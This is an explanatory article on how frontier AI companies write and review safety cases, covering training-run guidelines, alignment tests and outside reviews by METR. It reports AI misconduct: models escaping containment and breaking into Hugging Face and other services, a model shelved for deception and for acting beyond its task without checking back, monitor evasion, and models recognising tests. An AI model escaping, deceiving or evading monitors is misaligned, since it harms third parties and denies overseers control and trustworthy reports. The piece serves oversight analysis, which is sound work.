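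Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards might interrupt users' legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security. If the monitor flags an action in the API, the task stops. In ChatGPT, the user may be asked to review the action and decide whether to continue. The framework suggests testing such a safeguard with a study showing that users with the relevant expertise reliably understand the warnings and act on them in time. But an accountant who has asked Astra to tidy up some files may not be able to judge whether a strange network command is dangerous.

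### Would Google have had to stop?

Google DeepMind's safety case requirement for Cyber Uplift Level 1 applies only to external deployment. The company could keep developing a model that reached a cyber threshold as long as it had adequate security around the weights. The framework doesn't require approval for internal use either, unless the model has also reached the level for stealth and situational awareness or one of the levels for AI research.

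Google could therefore have kept training a model with Astra's hacking skills without a safety case. This matters because the Hugging Face break-in happened during testing, before OpenAI had released the model. Google's rules on stealth might cover a similar model because it could evade oversight, but its hacking skills alone would not be enough.

There is also less of a record for judging whether Google's veto works. The only safety case the company has mentioned, for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, did not stop the release. The most likely example of a delay is Gemini 4 Argon, which Google at first withheld from the public. Reviewers might have rejected a wider first release, or Google might have proposed a limited one itself so that the assessment would pass. If Google proposed the limits, having reviewers would still have had a useful effect, but there would be no rejected safety case.

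### GPT-6.1 Astra

The clearest example of a stopped release is GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October but confirmed on 28 September that it would not release it. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back.

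These are serious faults in a model meant to work alone. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model was supposed to be a major improvement at handling tasks without human help. OpenAI gave up a stronger product weeks before its launch, which is good evidence that bad test results can stop a release there. The decision also answers some of the criticism of OpenAI's alignment tests, since a company that only wanted reassuring results would have had little reason to act on bad ones.

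It is less clear that a failed argument stopped the release. The faults Jain described correspond to claims in OpenAI's framework. A developer who claims value alignment has to show "sufficiently minimal indications" of deception, and one who claims instruction alignment has to show that the model stays within its task. If a Safeguards Report for GPT-6.1 Astra had relied on either claim, these results would have refuted that claim. But the framework also lets a report rely on other claims, such as good oversight. OpenAI could have tried to argue that its monitors would catch the model's misbehaviour, but it either rejected that argument or never made it.

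Jain's phrase about not meeting "the bar" suggests a standard for alignment that applies regardless of other safeguards. OpenAI already had something like this for GPT-6 Astra, which had to pass a "blocking" alignment evaluation before anyone could use it internally. This kind of test is simpler than a safety case and harder to evade by argument, but its weakness is that it doesn't require anyone to explain why a passing result should be trusted.

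### Did OpenAI disband its preparedness team?

A weak safety case can stop a release only if someone competent looks for its weaknesses. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models. According to a summary of the report in *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the work continued, but senior staff in existing teams were now separately responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI reportedly described the change as streamlining before its stock market listing.

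An OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin's outlet that "we have not disbanded the Preparedness team", and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Both accounts describe the same people doing the work, and differ mostly on whether that arrangement still counts as a team.

The reorganisation would not have broken any rule, because OpenAI's framework gives the decisions to SAG and leadership, but it could still affect the quality of the arguments they receive. Some of the worst risks span several areas, and specialists who each assess one area might miss them. For example, a model that is good at hacking and can also work alone for days is more dangerous than either ability suggests. Jain would be the obvious person to notice such a combination. She also explained the shelving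 of GPT-6.1 Astra two months later, so OpenAI could still stop a release under the new arrangement.

### Argument, incident or test score?

OpenAI's decisions in 2026 had different causes, and only some of them say much about its Safeguards Reports.

| Decision | Main cause | What stopped or changed |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week training pause | The Hugging Face break-in | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment |
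| Partial pause on Astra from 7 August | Test results and expert judgement that Critical capability was possible | Internal work that fell short of new security requirements |
| Hold on the largest training run, until 28 August | The break-in, and a lack of evidence about alignment and security | The run itself |
| Limits on Astra's cyber abilities | The Critical finding | Access for most users |
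| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Alignment tests | The release |

The break-in revealed a bad argument that OpenAI had apparently acted on without testing. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributed this to the company underestimating what the model could do. In effect, OpenAI had relied on an inability argument. A written version would have needed evidence that the model could not escape its test environment, and someone might have asked for that evidence before the model escaped.

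The hold on the largest training run is the closest example of a decision that depended on an argument. OpenAI wanted to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", so the lack of a good enough case was a reason to wait, as it should be with a safety case. But the decision was about training rather than release, and OpenAI made it after an incident had already exposed the problem.

The partial pause on Astra and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra both followed from test results, but such results can't stop anything without some reasoning about why they matter. High scores on hacking tests matter because of the framework's account of what a hacker could do with the model, and deception in a test does because the model might deceive people elsewhere. OpenAI may have carefully recorded this reasoning in its internal reports, and SAG may have discussed it at length.

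The public might also never learn that a Safeguards Report had failed. If SAG sent one back and staff spent three weeks improving a monitor, outsiders would see only a slightly later launch date. The lack of a published rejection is therefore weak evidence that SAG has never rejected a report. OpenAI could give much better evidence by publishing how often SAG has asked for more tests or stronger safeguards, and how often leadership has overruled it.

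## What would OpenAI's safety cases for training runs require?

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed that AI companies write down why a frontier reinforcement learning run is safe before they start or continue it. It called the ideal version of this document a safety case. Under the proposal, someone outside the team that wrote the argument would look for flaws in it, and any one of several senior leaders could stop the run. This procedure is stronger than the one for Safeguards Reports. But OpenAI has apparently not published a safety case for any run of its own, and it hasn't said how much risk would be acceptable in one.

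### The two escapes behind the guidelines

The OpenAI models that escaped and hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 also broke into four services that OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Immediately afterwards, OpenAI paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the paused runs case by case to decide which could safely resume.

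In August, OpenAI said it had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning, which it considered the riskiest work. It left some other runs in which models used tools unmonitored. Prioritizing the riskiest work is sensible, but it is safe only if the unmonitored runs are harmless, and the July incident showed that they weren't. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

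By mid-August, OpenAI had started to isolate its research systems more strictly, so that breaking through one barrier would not be enough for a model to reach the internet. On 20 September, an internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that a kill switch also failed. The incident shows that a safety case has to allow for two safeguards failing in the same incident. It doesn't prove that the finished system would have failed, because OpenAI was still introducing the August controls.

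OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models again. It published the guidelines during this second pause and resumed training on 1 October.

### What the document would cover

OpenAI wrote that "structured safety documentation" should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and that it would ideally amount to a safety case. It called safety cases "an aspirational north star". It did not promise more because, it said, each new level of capability brings new complexity, which makes it hard to be as rigorous about AI models as about aircraft or nuclear plants. A team could therefore follow the guidelines with a document that falls well short of a safety case.

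The most detailed account of OpenAI's guidelines is *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on a Chinese financial news site. The safety case should cover alignment training, containment and monitoring.

Alignment training should make the model less likely to misbehave. OpenAI wants people and automated systems to review the training data, and developers to adjust the graders that score the model's work. AI agents should find and repair faulty training tasks, because a model that can get a high score by cheating will learn to cheat. Developers should also track "metagaming", in which a model recognises a test and changes its behaviour.

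Containment limits what a misbehaving model can reach. The guidelines call for several layers of protection around both the sandbox (the closed environment in which the model works) and the computers that host it. Red teams should attack these layers continuously. Developers should also keep records that nobody can alter of what agents do in training, evaluations and internal use. Ordinary logs would be poor evidence of a model's behavior if the model could break into the system storing them and change them.

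Monitoring should catch nearly all misbehaviour of known types. As in the Safeguards Report, the restriction to known types is important, because a monitor built to recognise past misconduct may miss a new kind.

In Clymer and colleagues' terms, alignment training supports a trustworthiness argument, while containment and monitoring support a control argument. None of these three measures relies on the model being too weak to do harm. This is the right choice for frontier training, because the run is meant to make the model stronger.

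That purpose also makes these safety cases harder to write than safety cases for deployment. Before deployment, a company can test the same model it will release, but a training run keeps changing the model, so evidence from the first week may be out of date by the sixth. The safety case has to cover everything the model might be able to do by the end of the run, or the team has to renew it along the way. OpenAI's wording covers runs that are already under way, which leaves room for renewal, but it doesn't specify a fixed interval or increase in capability that would require renewal.

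### Dissent, vetoes and careers

Once the safety case is ready, someone outside the authoring team writes a dissenting report. This person looks for weaknesses in the argument and independently assesses the risk, and the training team has to respond.

This addresses the confirmation bias that Leveson and others saw as the main weakness of safety cases. It also resembles the "risk case" that Clymer and colleagues proposed in 2024, though a dissenting report can be narrower. The dissenter only has to show that the safety case has a gap, not that the run is dangerous. In July, for instance, a dissenter might have asked why nobody was monitoring certain evaluations. However, the training team only has to answer the objections, with no reported requirement that the answer satisfy the dissenter.

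The safety case then goes to senior leaders, including a head of research or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If the argument has a fatal flaw and each of these three has an independent 50% chance of noticing it, the chance that at least one of them does is 87.5% (1 − 0.5³). They will also stop some safe runs. If each wrongly rejects a sound argument 10% of the time, about 27% of sound arguments will fail (1 − 0.9³).

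The true benefit is probably smaller, because the leaders read the same document and work closely together. One of them may also want the run to go ahead. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports that the leaders in charge of a run, such as heads of research and vice-presidents, should be accountable for its safety case and the response to any incident. If the leader in charge is one of the three reviewers and would never veto the run, the chance of catching the flaw falls to 75%.

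Even so, an individual veto is much stronger than the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation on a release. The procedure's strength depends heavily on whether the chief executive could overrule a veto, which neither 卜 nor 凤凰网 mentions.

OpenAI also wants the leaders' performance reviews to reflect their accountability. This gives them a reason to care about the safety case before anything goes wrong. It could also tempt them to classify an incident as minor, although records that can't be altered and open investigations would make that harder.

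David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, doubted that rules were the main problem. He left the company and published an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he blamed OpenAI's culture. He thought the company's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care, and frontier labs needed the rigour of nuclear plants. OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

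Robinson's criticism was about launches, but it applies to dissenting reports too. A dissenter who gets the safety case two days before a run is due to start, with thousands of expensive chips waiting, can find only the obvious faults. The published accounts of the guidelines include no minimum time for this review.

### When would a run have to stop?

A veto can stop a training run before it starts or when it comes up for renewal. The guidelines also include two ways to stop a run between those points.

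The first is automatic. If nobody acknowledged a priority alert by a deadline, the affected run would pause. This would help when nobody is at a desk to respond, such as in the middle of the night, but not when someone acknowledges the alert and lets the run continue. OpenAI's August rule on pausing after top-priority alerts partly covers that case.

False alarms could make these rules burdensome. If ten episodes in a run of a million contain serious misconduct, a monitor that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will raise about 1,010 alerts, of which only nine or ten are real. Staff who have dismissed a hundred false alerts in a row may not look closely at the next one. OpenAI's layers of automated checks should reduce the number of alerts, but each extra check could also discard a real case.

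Second, OpenAI should have a plan ready in case somebody discovers a problem that could invalidate a safety case, such as a new security flaw. The plan should pause every run that relies on that case. Toulmin's rebuttals are useful here, because if a safety case lists the conditions under which it would fail, staff can use that list to decide when to stop. The reasoning behind the September pause was much the same, since a model's behavior had just shown that a training environment could not contain it.

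OpenAI has since described faster controls. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that the company now trains models without an internet connection, and that the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online. OpenAI can also halt a model's output in research workloads within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

The 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the order. If the August targets still apply, up to an hour could pass before that. The automatic stop removes most of that delay for a model that reaches the internet, but not for one that does damage inside OpenAI's own network.

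### Who can see the evidence?

The guidelines give OpenAI's internal oversight bodies, such as the board's Safety and Security Committee, access to the safety cases. Auditors should also see enough of the underlying material to check whether the argument holds. This improves on the Preparedness Framework, which doesn't require anyone to show the committee a Safeguards Report before a release. But the committee would be in a stronger position if it received every safety case, instead of only being allowed to look at them.

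After a serious misalignment incident, researchers should run experiments to find the cause. In an ablation, they remove one part of the training and check whether the misbehaviour disappears. In resampling, they run the model again from the same point to see how often it repeats the behaviour. If a model that attacked a server once does so again in 300 of 1,000 reruns, the attack was not a rare event.

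Investigators should give staff regular updates, and employees can ask for the original records and for samples from the misaligned model. This would let employees outside the investigation dispute its conclusions. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) also reports that OpenAI wants to be able to trace where else a misaligned model's output went. The model may have written training data for another model or graded that model's answers. If so, deleting the first model would not remove the problem.

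OpenAI promises that if something goes wrong, it will notify affected third parties as soon as possible and publish its findings and planned improvements after the investigation. The guidelines mention no deadline for finishing an investigation. They also allow OpenAI to keep the safety case used to approve the run internal.

### Did the resumed run have a safety case?

The obvious first use for the guidelines was the frontier reinforcement learning run that OpenAI resumed on 1 October, shortly after stopping it because of an escape. It is unclear whether OpenAI wrote a safety case for the run, or whether anyone outside the company saw one.

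A complete process would have been hard to fit into the three days between the guidelines and the resumption. Somebody would have had to write the case, somebody else to critique it, and the leaders to read both the case and the critique. But OpenAI may have started earlier, since it was already putting the recommendations into practice when it published them.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, posted on 23 October, describes the company's preparations. OpenAI had built offline environments and used its strongest models to attack them. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines (simulated computers that keep a program separate from the real one), new routes to the internet, and ways for supposedly isolated tasks to communicate. The post ends with a section on resuming training with stronger defences, but none of its headings refers to a safety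 case.

The red-teaming is good evidence for the containment part of a safety case, because OpenAI learned about weaknesses from its own agents instead of from another victim. However, a red team of existing models is only as capable as the best of them, and the training run might produce a more capable model. OpenAI could address this by pausing training at intervals and having the partly trained model attack a copy of its own sandbox.

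### How the design compares with a Safeguards Report

The table applies the five tests from the start of this reference to both documents. The right-hand column describes what OpenAI proposed, because no completed safety case is public.

| Test | Safeguards Report | Safety case for a training run |
|---|---|---|
| A stated claim about a stated use | Severe harm from a particular deployment | Risk from a particular training run, with no standard wording for the claim |
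| A level of acceptable risk set in advance | "Sufficiently minimize", with no figure | None reported |
| Written reasoning from evidence to claim | Not required between the test results and the remaining risk | Required of a full safety case, which is still an aspiration |
| A challenge from someone other than the author | Review by the Safety Advisory Group | A dissenting report that the team must answer, then review by senior leaders |
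| A decision that changes if the argument fails | The group recommends and leadership decides | Any one reviewer can veto the run |

The biggest additions are in the last two rows. The timing is also new. A Safeguards Report usually concerns a model that is nearly ready for use, whereas under the guidelines the argument would come before the training that makes the model dangerous.

The missing level of risk matters more for training runs than it did for releases. Neither the July nor the September escape came close to what OpenAI counts as severe harm. A training team could therefore have correctly argued that its run was very unlikely to cause severe harm, even though the model could still have broken into another company's systems.

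A useful limit would have to cover smaller failures, such as a model gaining unauthorised access to an outside system during a run. OpenAI might require the chance of this to be below 1 in 1,000, to use an invented number. Nobody could estimate the risk precisely, but OpenAI now has two known escapes and a record of its runs, so it could tell when an estimate was far too optimistic. Without some limit, each of the three reviewers has to decide privately what justifies a veto.

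### What happened to the framework rewrite?

In August, OpenAI said it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework to bring together the safeguards for training and deployment. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described this as a complete rewrite, which is more than OpenAI had promised. The September guidelines mention work on "a framework to codify these practices", which could be the new Preparedness Framework or a separate document.

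No new version of the framework appears among the posts from 7 October to 9 November on OpenAI's *Safety* news page. The company did publish an updated Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads. On 18 November, OpenAI published an overview of its safeguards for research, internal use and public release. The overview includes much of what a new framework would have to cover, but safety cases don't appear in its headings.

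The delay leaves it unclear how the guidelines fit into OpenAI's rules. The accounts by 卜 and 凤凰网 don't describe what the Safety Advisory Group would do when the three leaders review a training run. They also don't connect the safety cases to the halt rule for Critical models. A new framework could do so by requiring an approved safety case for training to continue, which would supply part of the missing Critical standard.

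### A proposal for every lab

On 30 November, OpenAI extended the idea to its competitors in *People must remain in control of the future*. Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, argue there for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), in a piece of the same title, quotes their two principles, that the limits should evolve and that passing each capability threshold should require "demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place".

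The second principle puts the burden of proof on the developer, as a safety case does. It would also make it harder for labs to justify weak safeguards by pointing to a competitor's. If every lab had to meet the same requirement, a careful lab would lose less by waiting. OpenAI writes that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

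OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model that typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. If that probability rises to one in two, the perplexity falls to 2. The score takes little compute to calculate, and labs could compare their models if they used the same text and counted tokens the same way.

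But perplexity wouldn't work well as a trigger for the runs that the September guidelines cover. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks, which can make it much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text. The model could therefore become far more dangerous without crossing a perplexity threshold. Perplexity would work better as a signal that a new base model needs a fresh safety case before reinforcement learning begins.

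The proposed first threshold partly avoids this problem, because it would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That test may already be hard to pass, since Astra evaded OpenAI's monitors when told to.

Constantin notes that OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs comply or what would happen to a lab that didn't. Downes calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is harsh, because requiring labs to demonstrate safeguards would limit them if someone had the power to reject the demonstration. OpenAI gave that power to its own senior leaders in the September guidelines, but it has not yet proposed who would hold it over the whole industry.

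## Has anyone outside the companies checked the arguments?

Outsiders often test Google's and OpenAI's models, and several groups have compared or graded the companies' published frameworks. Outsiders much more rarely read a company's full argument that a model is safe and judge whether the argument is sound. The clearest example comes from Anthropic, which has let METR review its risk reports since 2025. No comparable review of a Google safety case or an OpenAI Safeguards Report appears to be public.

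These checks find different faults. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute showed that particular attacks got past OpenAI's biological safeguards. Someone grading a framework might notice that it sets no limit on acceptable risk. Someone reviewing the argument for releasing Gemini 3 Pro could have asked why Google tested whether the model could carry out a cyberattack alone, when the threshold was about helping human attackers.

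METR's 2025 work on gpt-oss examined OpenAI's method but not the decision to release the weights, so it was something between a test and a review.

### Grading the frameworks

The most detailed comparison is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. They scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 scores, they quoted the relevant text, explained their reasoning and suggested an improvement.

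Anthropic scored highest, with 34% of the available marks, and Cohere lowest, with 8%, so neither Google DeepMind nor OpenAI scored above 34%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that matched the best framework on every criterion.

| Group of criteria | What a company should set out | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | How it finds known and unknown dangers | 16% | 47% |
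| Risk analysis and evaluation | How much risk it accepts, and how it measures that risk | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Which safeguards it will use, and how it checks them | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, and who checks the decision | 20% | 75% |
| **Overall** | | **18%** | **54%** |

The highest score in risk analysis and evaluation was lower than in any other group of criteria, though this group matters most for a safety case. Under SaferAI's ideal, a company first states how likely and how severe a harm it will accept. It then matches each level of danger with a level of protection and uses a model of the risk to explain why that protection keeps the harm below the limit. Toulmin called this kind of explanation a warrant. All twelve companies, including Google DeepMind and OpenAI, scored below 25% on defining the limit, so most lacked a clear standard for their protections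 to meet.

The governance scores show a different weakness in Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's frameworks, which had no senior risk officer. Only Anthropic described the role in any detail, though G42, Cohere and Microsoft mentioned something similar. Adding one would be fairly easy, since other industries already know how to set up the role.

These totals look very low partly because the researchers compared a young field with industries that have decades of practice. The researchers acknowledge that low scores may be natural at this stage. The study dates from December 2025, so it doesn't cover the changes Google DeepMind made in April 2026 or the legal framework OpenAI added in May.

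Other comparisons cover more than the frameworks or don't give scores. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, publishes an AI Safety Index. SaferAI's researchers describe it as having 33 indicators in six domains, many of them about companies' safety practices beyond their frameworks. A company could therefore get a better grade in the Index without changing its framework. The website AI Lab Watch also graded companies on more than their written policies.

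METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes frameworks side by side, which makes differences in wording easy to see. It doesn't score the frameworks, so readers must decide which differences matter. The November 2024 edition compared Google DeepMind's, OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks under eight themes, including accountability and the conditions for halting development.

### What a good grade would prove

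SaferAI's researchers warn that a company's written commitments may not reflect what it does. They also say they assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and that scoring involves subjective judgement.

These limits are serious for safety cases because a framework's grade measures how much the company has promised, and how clearly. The researchers count a safety case as one kind of "assurance process", so a company can earn credit for promising one. But the quality of the safety case Google wrote for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think does not affect the score of the framework that required it.

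Even that is useful, because it is hard to show that a company has broken a vague promise. The researchers hope that public grades will push companies to be more specific, but California's SB 53 may push them the other way. It allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that replaces "may consider" with "will" therefore gets a better grade but takes on more legal risk. The fine would be small for Google, but a public finding that it broke its own safety rules would be embarrassing.

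The researchers concluded that the frameworks might be more useful for helping companies improve their own risk management than for helping outsiders hold the companies to account. Someone has to read the argument about a particular model to find out whether that model is safe.

### Anthropic's argument in eight claims

Anthropic began publishing such arguments in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk from misaligned actions by the company's models was very low but not negligible. Anthropic released it with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR. METR (2025) agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. Its main disagreement was that Claude Opus 4 could in theory do a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the report's evaluations would not have exposed.

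Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is much more ambitious. Its section on misalignment distinguishes between problems the company knows about and problems it might have missed. A missed problem could be pervasive, affecting the model's behaviour nearly everywhere, or it could appear only in certain contexts. The argument has eight main claims:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities they could use without being noticed.
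2. The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
3. Severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts is low.
5. Anthropic would probably mitigate catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment.
6. It is somewhat likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from pervasive misalignment.
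7. The threat modelling is sufficient.
8. The risk that someone has deliberately engineered misalignment into a model is low.

The third claim is an obvious target for critics, because Anthropic is only somewhat confident about the sixth and so needs strong support for the third. It offers four reasons for the third claim: its experience with earlier models, exercises in which staff designed training to produce misalignment, the training processes behind the current models, and its alignment tests. It says that each of these makes hidden, pervasive misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that together they make it "very unlikely".

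That can work if the reasons are independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a critic starts with even odds that a model is misaligned, and that each piece of evidence is three times as likely to turn up if the model is fine. Four independent pieces change the odds to 81 to 1 in favor of the model being fine, or about a 1.2% chance of misalignment. But if all four would be misleading for the same reason, they count as only one piece, so the odds are 3 to 1 and the chance of misalignment is 25%.

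If a model recognised tests and behaved well in them, the alignment tests would be less reliable as evidence. Experience with earlier models could also be less reliable, if those models had done the same. Anthropic acknowledges in its list of limitations that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes.

### METR's verdict

METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. It attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

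In effect, METR accepted an inability argument and was unconvinced by much of the rest. The inability argument was enough for the models in question, but Anthropic can't simply reuse it for a stronger model. METR also wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, so the company might have written much the same report about more dangerous models.

Jurkovic and colleagues called their review "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. The review came 97 days after the period covered by the report ended on 15 July, so it could not have affected the original decisions to use those models.

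METR also reviewed only one section of Anthropic's report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* argues that the most serious disclosure was in another section, on chemical and biological weapons. According to the article, Anthropic's filters against helping with such weapons had not covered contractors' chats for eleven months. Most press coverage had instead led with Anthropic raising its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Journalists could find a problem outside METR's review because Anthropic had published the report.

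### How a review catches a bad argument

An earlier review shows more clearly what this kind of check adds. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. Part of its evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) found several faults:

- The sample was too small and the answer options too coarse.
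- The framing of the questions could have affected the answers, and METR's own research had found that people answer such surveys inaccurately.
- Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".
- The argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely.

METR agreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's report, but it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key field.

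Neither testing Opus 4.6 nor grading Anthropic's framework would have revealed the miscounted answer. The last fault is the most important because it concerns a danger that the argument left out. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report and wrote a second review of the planned changes.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Google has a similar threshold for AI research, and in its report on Gemini 4 Argon it says the model was not significantly accelerating that research from end to end. No outside reviewer has publicly confirmed or disputed Google's claim.

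### Have Google and OpenAI let anyone in?

Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both given METR some access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR focused on "rogue deployments", in which agents would run without the company's permission or control.

This went further than testing a finished model, because METR was assessing a risk inside the companies. But METR made its own argument about that risk rather than examining a safety case that Google or OpenAI had relied on. An outsider's separate assessment may well be more informative than a review of the company's argument, especially if that argument is poor, but it doesn't show whether the people who approved a release had a good argument to rely on.

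OpenAI has since offered outside reviewers more access. On 23 September, the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported that OpenAI would let outside organisations assess the safety of models during training and development. Five days later, in its guidelines for training runs, OpenAI proposed giving auditors enough access to check a safety case.

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* made the offer more concrete by naming four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. They are to evaluate the company's safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models. They will work on site in a secure environment, under protocols that cover discussions with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

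These subjects match the alignment, containment and monitoring parts of a training safety case fairly well. An assessor could learn that a monitor misses a certain kind of attack. It is less clear whether assessors will also read OpenAI's argument that the monitor is good enough. Neither safety cases nor Safeguards Reports appear in the announcement's headings. OpenAI could settle this by asking one of the four to review a Safeguards Report and publish its verdict.

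Google does not appear to have opened a safety case to outside review.

### Do secrets rule out a review?

Companies have good reasons to keep some details from the public. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the information could help malicious people and that some of it, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Google gave the first of these reasons when it withheld its threat models for Deep Think.

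Neither reason justifies withholding the argument from every outside reader. A reviewer can read the full text under a confidentiality agreement and publish a verdict that leaves out the dangerous parts. For a review in March 2026, METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of its report on Opus 4.6, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. In October, Anthropic had the right to redact or block METR's review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

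The October review also shows why the full text matters. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Redaction works less well when the confidential information is itself the evidence. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR freely shared its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". To show how much AI is speeding up its research, a company may have to reveal how it does that research. Anthropic's rivals would want to know this, and a faster race could itself be dangerous.

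METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its findings depended on them. Its report also listed the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, so readers at least know roughly what is missing.

Much of what Google and OpenAI have withheld is less sensitive than this. A rival couldn't build a better model from the experts' estimates of how much Deep Think would help an attacker. It also wouldn't learn much from the biology thresholds OpenAI declined to share with METR during the gpt-oss review. Publishing the level of risk a company accepts wouldn't help attackers the way publishing exactly which attacks a monitor misses would. If Google and OpenAI still want to keep such figures private, they could show them to a reviewer.

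### Who checks the reviewer?

Redacted review means trusting the reviewer, and METR has close ties to the industry. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. He cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. He thinks METR would probably have to withdraw altogether if its staff who deal with Anthropic had to be as independent as financial auditors. He adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can take away whatever authority METR has.

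Anthropic has since given METR deeper access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff can now use nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis. This answers part of the criticism, but the six work with hardware and office space that Anthropic provides, and METR still can't stop Anthropic from releasing a model.

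METR's record is hard to interpret. It has sharply criticised Anthropic's reasoning, which a compliant reviewer would have little reason to do. But in October 2025 and in May, October and November 2026, it agreed with the company that the risk was low or very low. That agreement alone doesn't count against METR, because an honest reviewer would have reached the same verdicts if the risk was low. METR's independence will face a harder test when it thinks a risk is high and Anthropic wants to go ahead.

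Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders shouldn't have to rely on a reviewer's judgement. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can form their own views and spot a reviewer who is too friendly to the company. Publishing would also let rival companies copy safety methods that work.

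She doubts that reviewing safety cases should be the priority. In her view, companies' public claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify, and none of them covers all the important questions. She would rather have outside investigators form their own hypotheses and look for evidence. This would have helped with Anthropic's February argument, which left out an entire path to harm.

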